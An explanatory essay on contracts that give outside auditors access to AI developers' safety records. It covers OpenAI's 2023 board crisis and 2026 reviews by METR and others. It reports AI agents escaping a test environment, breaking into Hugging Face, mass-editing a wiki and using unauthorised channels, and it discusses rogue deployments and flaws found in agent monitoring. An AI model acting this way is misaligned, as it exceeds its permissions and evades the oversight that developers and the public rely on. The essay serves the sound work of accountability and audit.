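# Written access agreements for external auditors of AI developers' safety records

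## What is a written access agreement, and when is one needed?

A written access agreement is a contract or protocol under which a developer of artificial intelligence lets someone from outside its management read its safety records and question its staff. It sets out which records that person may inspect, whom they may interview and what they may publish afterwards. Accountants, safety inspectors and corporate buyers have long worked under such agreements. AI developers adopted them later and without a template. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators explained that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what goes into their reports.

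The law leaves most of this to private negotiation. NPR found no statute that requires third-party evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. For now, whether outsiders see anything beyond the published material therefore depends on what the developer has agreed to in writing.

### Safety records

Safety records are the documents and data that show how a developer handles risk: test results, logs from training and from software that monitors models in use, incident reports, risk assessments, board papers, and staff messages relevant to safety. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo's list of what an auditor might need includes internal evaluations, incident reports, red-team transcripts (records of testers' attempts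 to make a model misbehave), and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An OpenAI announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names other items, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

Reviewers ask for weights and checkpoints, though these are not records in the ordinary sense, so that they can rerun a test rather than only read its results in a log.

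Different records cover different parts of an incident. Suppose an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself, reaches a website it had no permission to use. The monitoring log would show when this happened, and the incident report would show when engineers noticed. The staff messages would show whether anyone proposed halting the training run, and the board papers would show what management told the directors. A reviewer who gets only the log can establish what the agent did, but almost nothing about who knew.

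New models often come with a system card, a report that summarises test results, and the cards and risk reports of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, run to hundreds of pages. But developers choose what goes into these documents. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceding in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Developers can leave out whole incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked another company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits.

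### Who wants to read them

An outside reviewer is any auditor, evaluator or investigator not employed by the developer under review. Without an agreement on access, the reviewer sees only what the public sees: the released model, the system card, and whatever employees choose to reveal.

A successor board consists of directors who take office after a dispute, a resignation, a restructuring or a sale. Company law generally gives directors the right to inspect the company's records. But a new director can't ask for a file without knowing it exists, and the managers who know about it may be the people under review.

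The buyer of a company sees only what the seller chooses to show until the deal closes, when the buyer takes control and can open any records that have survived.

The need for an agreement depends on who is reviewing and what they want to examine. Anyone with an account can test a released model without a special contract. For an outside reviewer who wants to know what happened during training, or inside the company before release, a contract is in practice the only dependable way to get access. New directors and new owners have other ways to get access, so they need written terms mainly for the period before they take control, or when they want an independent person to review the records on their behalf and want others to believe the result.

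### Kinds of review

People use "audit" loosely for several activities that call for quite different access.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do and whether it does things its developer did not intend. OpenAI describes independent evaluation as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. Independent evaluations of its GPT-5 model covered long-horizon autonomy, deception and offensive hacking, among other subjects. Evaluators can do this kind of work with very few records. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the model through its programming interface, with the model's raw reasoning visible, along with a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve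 its post.

An audit checks whether people at a company follow the practices they claim to follow, or a standard that someone else has set. Much of the information an auditor needs is in files, but some is known only to the people who work there. Chiodo emphasizes the people, and told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

In an "embedded evaluation", the reviewer works inside the developer for weeks or months, during training as well as before a release, and may test models, carry out an audit or do both. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI systems, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with one researcher each. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and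 some technical staff, and worked on company devices that never left the building.

A company or its board commissions an internal investigation, usually after something has gone wrong and often through a law firm, to find out what happened and who was responsible. The investigators may see far more than any outside evaluator does, but the client owns the report and can often withhold it under privilege, the legal right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential. This is true even when the investigators come from an outside firm, so even a thorough internal investigation is a poor substitute for an outside review.

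Due diligence is a buyer's inspection of a company before purchase, to learn what it is worth and what liabilities come with it. Safety records matter to the extent that they affect price or legal exposure. Only the buyer receives the findings. If the buyer and seller are competitors, they may appoint a clean team, a small group that can read the sensitive records before the sale closes and that both sides keep out of commercial decisions.

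### The parts of an agreement

Ten matters need settling. A reviewer who leaves one of them open can expect the developer to settle it later.

- Parties: who signs, and for whom. A signature from the company binds more than a letter from one executive, and the reviewer needs to know whether subsidiaries that hold models or data come under it too.
- Scope: the models, the period and the questions that the review covers.
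- Records: the categories of document and data that the developer will open, how long it must keep them, and whether the reviewer can search for files or has to request each one.
- Interviews: which employees the reviewer may question, and whether a manager or lawyer sits in. Some developers use an approved-staff list, which names the employees they have cleared to talk.
- Confidentiality: what each side must keep secret. The duty runs both ways, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue, because evaluators also have something to protect, such as test questions that lose their value once a developer has seen them.
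- Publication: what the reviewer may publish, and who has the last word. Here the parties deal with redaction, the removal of confidential material before a report comes out, and sometimes with attestation, a formal statement in which the developer confirms a fact so that the reviewer can print it.
- Payment: fees, and also benefits in kind. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms, NPR reports.
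- Duration: when access begins and ends, and how much notice either side must give.
- Change of control: whether access continues when the power to run the company passes to others, by sale, merger, restructuring or replacement of the board.
- Remedies: what the reviewer can do if the developer breaks the terms. The options range from a public statement to arbitration or a court order. In settlements with regulators there may also be a monitor, an independent person who checks that the company keeps its word.

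The terms on this list that cover duration and remedies matter in practice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, had agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. SecureBio cut down its plans to fit the five days and then received four. It disclosed the shortfall, and NPR mentions no other recourse.

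### Why the terms come first

SecureBio's four days came when no dispute was under way. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said in the same report that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

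A dispute makes the imbalance worse, because the people under review, who already hold the records, then have their own reasons to withhold them. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he believed showed a loss of control. Once a state is suing, any internal incident report may become evidence, and a company's lawyers will probably advise against showing one to a volunteer. A developer that signed an access agreement a year earlier would have given the same consent at little risk.

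Meanwhile, evidence is being lost. Staff leave, and an employer cannot order a former employee to give an interview. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. A reviewer who arrived the following month would have had to find him on their own. Files can also be lost without bad faith, because companies routinely delete old logs and chat messages to save space or to limit what a court might later demand. A duty to preserve records therefore helps only if it takes effect before they are deleted.

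A change of owner can also affect a reviewer's access. If a buyer acquires the company's shares, the company normally remains a party to its contracts, though the new owner can use any termination right the old one negotiated. If the buyer takes only the models, code and staff, the access agreement may remain with the original company, which no longer has them. A public promise by a chief executive who has since left gives a reviewer even less protection.

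When the parties agree terms early, they don't know what will go wrong, so a contract that lists particular models and dates may miss the one incident that matters. Drafters can reduce this problem, though not remove it, by naming categories of record instead of individual files and by specifying events, such as a serious incident, that give the auditor access to further records.

A developer might sign an access agreement early, rather than wait, to make its claims more credible. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues that a third party can do this by reading sensitive internal material and reporting only the conclusion, which gives no secrets away. Apollo has an interest in the answer because it does this work itself. Its argument seems sound, but it applies best to a developer that expects a favourable conclusion, and a developer is more likely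 to expect one before an incident than after. A developer that signs still does its own safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments complement a company's internal processes and do not replace them.

### How demand grew in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The agents had left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The obvious questions for outsiders were how the agents had been trained and monitored and who had noticed what, and the answers were in OpenAI's files.

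Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, called for slower progress in AI capabilities to give risk prevention time to keep up. His first step was for every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, meaning access to systems, documents and colleagues comparable to that of a staff member doing similar work. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

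Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and with immediate effect. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get a desk in the office, a badge, a company computer, direct access to employees, and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which a regulator's examiners work alongside the bank's staff. The evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

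Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Both statements were public pledges rather than contracts with a reviewer, and that difference began to show within weeks.

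Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of embedded assessments. Apollo's terms limit its access to agreed models, periods and questions.

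OpenAI presented these agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the access falls short of what Altman promised. He reads the omission as a sign of retreat, though he hopes he is wrong. Anthropic's evaluators had also begun work by then. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles he wants in legislation.

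## What did OpenAI's changes of board and corporate structure show?

OpenAI has been through the kinds of upheaval an access agreement has to survive. Its board broke up in November 2023, a rival's consortium bid for its assets in February 2025, and it completed its conversion to a for-profit company that October. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder whose company xAI competes with it, sued over the conversion, and his case brought internal papers and testimony from former directors into open court. Outsiders can now see much of what the directors, the lawyers and the public could find out each time.

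### An inquiry agreed in a crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work (Fortune, 2023). The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director, and he quit in protest. Investors pressed for Altman's return, employees threatened to leave, and he was back in his job within five days.

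Altman wanted the directors who had dismissed him to leave the board. In return, they demanded an independent inquiry into his conduct, according to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed.

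OpenAI publicly announced only that an independent committee of the new board would oversee "a review of the recent events". It did not say whether anyone would write a report, who would read it, or what questions it had to answer. By the time the new board considered those details, Toner and McCauley had left the board and could not object as members.

The committee's two members were Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. They interviewed several law firms and on 8 December chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin.

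Neither Taylor nor Summers had voted on the dismissal, which made them better placed than D'Angelo to judge it. But both had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Finding that he had to go would have meant dismissing him again and restarting the revolt his return had just ended. This was a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show bad faith. The departing directors could have reduced it by asking for a say in choosing the reviewer, and they had the leverage to ask because Altman's side wanted their seats.

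### What WilmerHale did and what OpenAI published

When the three-month review closed in March 2024, OpenAI reported that WilmerHale had read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. The lawyers examined management and governance complaints that had reached the old board, and further issues they identified themselves. OpenAI wrote that the committee had given them the resources and authority they needed and that "many" employees had cooperated, but it did not say how many had declined.

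According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion and that its November statement had accurately set out its reasons. But the firm also found that the board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The new board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

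If the November statement was accurate, the old directors believed that Altman had been less than candid with them. OpenAI published no finding on whether he had been, and it described no episode that raised the question. The finding about safety covers only the directors' motive. A board can dismiss a chief executive for misleading it about a safety approval without believing that the product was dangerous. So the finding does not show whether the directors had received accurate information about safety, which is what an outside reviewer would most want to know.

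"Did not mandate removal" is also a low standard. One person close to the inquiry told The New Yorker, as quoted in Mint, that the inquiry "did not conclude that Sam was a George Washington cherry tree of integrity".

Written terms could have dealt with this part by listing the questions in scope, such as whether management had told the directors the truth about safety approvals. The lawyers would then have had to answer each one or say why they couldn't.

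OpenAI announced reforms on the same day, including new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and extra board committees. None of the reforms it listed gave anyone outside the company a right to read its safety records.

### Whether a full report exists

Accounts differ on whether WilmerHale wrote down its findings. In March 2024, OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* reported that the lawyers had "submitted their report", which OpenAI then chose not to publish. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow says that he and Marantz confirmed that WilmerHale gave only oral briefings, and that the public got only a press release of about 800 words. He contrasts this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which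 ran to hundreds of published pages.

Farrow's version is better supported. He checked this point specifically, whereas a journalist might write "submitted their report" about any lawyer's conclusions. OpenAI wrote that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" and did not mention a written report, which also fits his account. The court file is consistent with it too. When Musk asked the judge to exclude evidence about the review, the disputed exhibits were board resolutions, the press release, emails about media coverage and a social media post. This is not proof, because a privileged report could exist without appearing on that list.

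Lawyers have an ordinary reason to report orally: an opponent in a later lawsuit can demand whatever they write. But a director who joins the board in 2027 and wants to know what WilmerHale found will have to rely on the memory of whoever attended the briefings. This was probably the easiest failure to prevent, because the departing directors needed only one sentence requiring a written report by a certain date and naming the people entitled to read it. OpenAI might have refused, but then the directors would have known what sort of inquiry they were getting before they gave up their seats.

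OpenAI could also make only limited use of the review in court. Musk argued, among other things, that the company had been selective in what it disclosed and what it withheld as privileged. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. She barred defence witnesses from saying that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because that would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself".

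The judge did not criticise the quality of WilmerHale's work, and a written report might have met the same objection. Still, a company that commissions a review to restore confidence should want one that an opponent can test, which requires a written record and an author who is free to answer questions about it.

### What the directors had been told about safety

The trial in spring 2026 revealed more about this than OpenAI's summary had. Toner testified that management routinely left directors uninformed about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who reported from the courtroom, add that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very well informed.

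Toner's inspection rights as a director did not help here because she did not know there was a launch to ask about. The board needed a rule requiring management to notify it before each release.

A request for records did work in another episode, if Farrow's account is right. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) relays his claim that in late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. This is the affair's strongest argument for access to original documents, but the check depended on a director being suspicious enough to ask. A written term could make it routine by having the panel send its decisions directly to the board or an outside reviewer, instead of leaving the chief executive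 to report them.

The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, is weaker. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true, and Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer's role was to say what the facts would mean if Molo proved them, so his answer is not evidence that the episode happened. A dated record of every release decision, including any decision that a model needs no review, would settle a dispute like this quickly, because a reviewer could see who had decided and when.

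Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so", according to DW. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to damage a competitor. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in video testimony that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before Altman was dismissed.

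The court never ruled on the merits of Musk's claims. After 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had filed them too late, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. The public therefore has sworn statements from both sides but no finding on whether Altman misled his board about safety.

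A reviewer with full access to the files might not have reached a clear answer either. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz says that he and Farrow found no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small incidents that convinced people like Sutskever they could not trust Altman with the technology. Marantz and Farrow interviewed more than a hundred people to learn this. An auditor whose agreement covered documents but not interviews would have missed most of it.

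### Papers that almost disappeared

Musk's lawyers eventually saw documents that no outside reviewer had seen. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that in July 2025, almost 20 months after Altman's dismissal, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about it.

Some of the most important documents were not meant to be kept. In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever compiled about 70 pages of memos, drawing on Slack messages and personnel documents, and sent them to three directors as disappearing messages. According to Mint, the memos accused Altman of deceiving executives and directors, including about internal safety protocols.

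The board also reviewed a memo about Brockman before it dismissed Altman. Musk's side knew only that the memo had been "self-deleting", so they had no reason to think they could still ask for it until they questioned Sutskever under oath. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson then ordered Sutskever to produce it. Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order two weeks later (MLex, 2025).

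A duty to preserve records would have helped if it had covered directors' private messages as well as the company's own systems. But it could have backfired if it had required Sutskever to file his memos where management could read them. He was gathering evidence against the chief executive, and the most likely reason he used disappearing messages is that he didn't want management to find them. Under such a rule, he might not have written the memos. A preservation clause therefore needs to provide a safe place for such papers, for instance with a lawyer who acts only for the independent directors, or with the outside reviewer.

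The way the Brockman memo came to light also bears on how to draft a records clause. Musk's lawyers could not have asked for the memo by name, but they learned of it by questioning Sutskever. The court ordered him to hand it over after he had left OpenAI, so a search of the company's servers might well have missed it. A reviewer who may only request files from a list could not have found it through questioning.

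### What access could not have changed

The old board used its legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. Toner said in 2024 that the four directors who voted for the dismissal had heard years of innocuous-sounding explanations and concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). They then acted without an inquiry and told the public very little. WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilise the company. Farrow, whose reporting is mostly unfavourable to Altman, also faults them for lacking strategy and transparency.

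Some trial witnesses blamed the OpenAI ouster on bad legal advice. The experts in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

A standing right to call in an outside reviewer might have helped the directors a little, by letting them establish the facts before they voted and giving them findings to show the staff. But WilmerHale's review took three months and the board lasted five days, so the reviewer would have had to finish before the crisis began. Even then, directors need enough support to act on what they learn, and a convincing report might not have stopped employees from threatening to leave or investors from backing Altman.

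### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI next changed its structure in October 2025, when it finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. The original nonprofit kept a stake of roughly a quarter, by Farrow and Marantz's account. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated the plan and did not object. California's signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's issued a letter of non-objection.

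Gonzalez Rogers identified both documents in her pretrial order for the Musk trial, without setting out their conditions, and excluded them. She reasoned that nobody from either office would be in court to be cross-examined, so the jury would hear only one side of a private negotiation. OpenAI's witnesses could mention that talks had taken place, but not the specifics or the outcome.

Unlike the promise of a review in 2023, the memorandum has a party other than OpenAI, the State of California. That is one clear advantage for an outside reviewer, but a reviewer who did not sign such a document normally cannot enforce it, and paragraph 23 provides that the memorandum has "no impact on any other case". A reviewer who wants a right to see OpenAI's safety records still needs a separate contract.

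The documents matter more to the people who oversee safety inside OpenAI, above all its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, they addressed their protest to this committee and two other internal bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, explains that they chose these recipients because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

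How much such a committee can oversee depends on whether it can demand files from any team or sees only what management passes on, and on whether it receives the same papers as the for-profit company's directors. It also depends on whether OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it changes the committee's powers or only afterwards, and on whether the duties lapse after some years. A committee that could block a release but had to rely on management's account of the tests would be no better off than Toner was in 2022, before she asked for the documentation.

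### A rival's bid for the assets

In February 2025 xAI bid for the assets of OpenAI, Inc., and Taylor testified that a consortium led by xAI had made a formal takeover offer. The bid failed, but if it had succeeded, OpenAI's incident reports and test results could have passed to a competitor whose owner was already suing the company.

The consortium bid for OpenAI's assets, so any access agreement could have stayed with OpenAI, Inc. while the models and records went to the consortium. An agreement can prevent this by barring the developer from selling the models or records unless the buyer takes over the agreement and preserves the records.

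The October 2025 conversion poses a milder version of the same problem. A reviewer who had signed only with the nonprofit would have had to check whether the agreement also bound the for-profit company. The parties can prevent this by having both entities sign in advance. A hostile buyer is harder to plan for, because a clause requiring the new owner to honour the agreement would not make it keep the employees who understand the records.

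## What have AI developers let outside reviewers see so far?

Musk's lawyers got OpenAI's internal papers through a court, but outside reviewers see only what developers agree to show them, and for several years that was mostly the models. METR's *Featured Research* lists tests of GPT-4 and Claude, in partnership with their developers, as early as March 2023. By 2025 OpenAI had voluntary agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain, and the American institute got early access to ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Some private testers could use versions of a model without its usual safeguards, or read its raw reasoning, and in return they accepted strict secrecy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from these contracts. One required testers to get OpenAI's written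 approval before they published research based on the work. Another classed the testers' own results and the terms of the contract as confidential, so testers would have needed OpenAI's permission to disclose those terms.

Anthropic began to open internal documents in 2025. That October, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR existing internal materials without redactions, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR reviewed the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It read the unredacted text and other materials, and it also reviewed the redactions Anthropic had made for the public version. Reviewing the redactions helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or a weak argument. But in both reviews, METR was responding to a case that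 Anthropic had written on a subject Anthropic had chosen.

### The Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

For its next project, METR started from its own questions and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, examined the risk during February and March that AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm there.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how they used those models internally. Some companies reported incidents to METR privately. METR also drew on information about the models' architecture (the design of the network) and the companies' descriptions of how they monitor their agents. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements,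 describes the project as a pilot in which each company received its own private report.

The public report came second, and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR included, according to a METR thread reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Control over evidence is weaker than control over conclusions, but it still matters because readers who can't see the evidence have to take the conclusions on trust.

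METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR says its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It made that claim in a letter to its supporters, so it may have overstated the benefit, but the reasoning is sound. A test of one model just before its release shows little about how hundreds of copies already behave inside the company, and METR now thinks periodic reviews of a whole company are the more promising method for this kind of risk.

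Some of the evidence was the companies' own statements, such as the claim that they had not intentionally trained their models to make their reasoning look legible. Someone with the training records could check such a claim. By the end of the year, two reviewers had agreements covering some of those records.

### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on an independent inquiry, and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, arrived that evening with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They initially had two days, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms of the work in unusual detail.

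The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how their reasoning developed and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries in a post the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. METR's post had also proposed asking whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but the agreement left these questions out. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of the company's own investigation. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged in the same post that an inquiry that also covered root causes could take weeks or months.

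OpenAI also chose the dates the review covered, 26 June to 13 July. It has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising its infrastructure after 13 July, but the review did not cover activity outside the chosen dates. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the relevant software that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came then. The transcripts supported the second date, but checking the first was out of scope.

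Within those limits, OpenAI gave the three reviewers extensive access. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work, including their raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut off from its own researchers too.

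Later visits gave the reviewers more complete evidence. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss agents that used the board without leaving those signs. After the reviewers complained of gaps in their second draft, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had touched the board and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The reviewers then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The results convinced them that they now had the vast majority of the relevant activity. A reviewer who can't search the files can therefore still test whether a selection is complete, if the developer provides a second record to compare it with. The original two-day plan would have left no time for this test.

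The records were too long for anyone to read in six days, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The reviewers gave most of the reading to AI agents, chiefly OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run them. OpenAI also raised the speed limit on their account tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. METR warns that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and that people struggled to check their work. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. Reviewers can make little use of records on this scale without the computing power to read them, so an agreement should probably provide it, and ideally also a model that the developer under review did not make.

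OpenAI agreed at the start that METR and Redwood could publicly describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It used this right to limit the report to thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. Their report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement was the reviewers' main protection because it let them warn readers about an important cut even if they and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe it.

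METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting in outside reviewers after the next incident. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

### The monitoring pilot at OpenAI

Meanwhile, METR and Redwood had another project at OpenAI under different rules. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organization stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic for three weeks in the spring, according to METR's *Updates*.

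OpenAI gave the two researchers internal code and documentation, but it had someone accompany them on site and kept their devices in the building. Reuters had reported that developers feared evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals, and keeping the devices on site directly addresses that fear. Evaluators could also expose information through carelessness. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

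Both the spring and summer exercises found previously unknown weaknesses in how the companies monitor their agents. OpenAI said it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A right to retest would have let them check.

OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to this in advance and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what had been redacted. In this pilot, OpenAI gave the reviewers more access to its systems than the Hugging Face team got but allowed them to tell the public less. Some caution about publishing the weak points of a working security system is reasonable, but it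 does not explain why reviewers should be unable to say that a passage is missing. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic set out the terms of the embedded evaluation that Amodei had promised a month earlier. Six METR employees now work there with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

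The comparison with a particular team is the most useful part of these terms. "Employee-like" is vague on its own because employees' access varies widely by role, but a METR evaluator who can't open a file can ask whether the risk team can open it.

The exclusion of architecture is the one most likely to cause trouble. In the spring, METR had used information about architecture to conclude that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out where a person could read them. If a developer ever built a model that could, a reviewer would need to know, and the evidence would be in the architecture. Anthropic is worried about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes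 justify it, but this requires internal approval, which leaves the decision with Anthropic.

Because of the same worry, the six have signed binding agreements, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but presumably it also stops the six from asking most of their colleagues to check a finding before they publish it.

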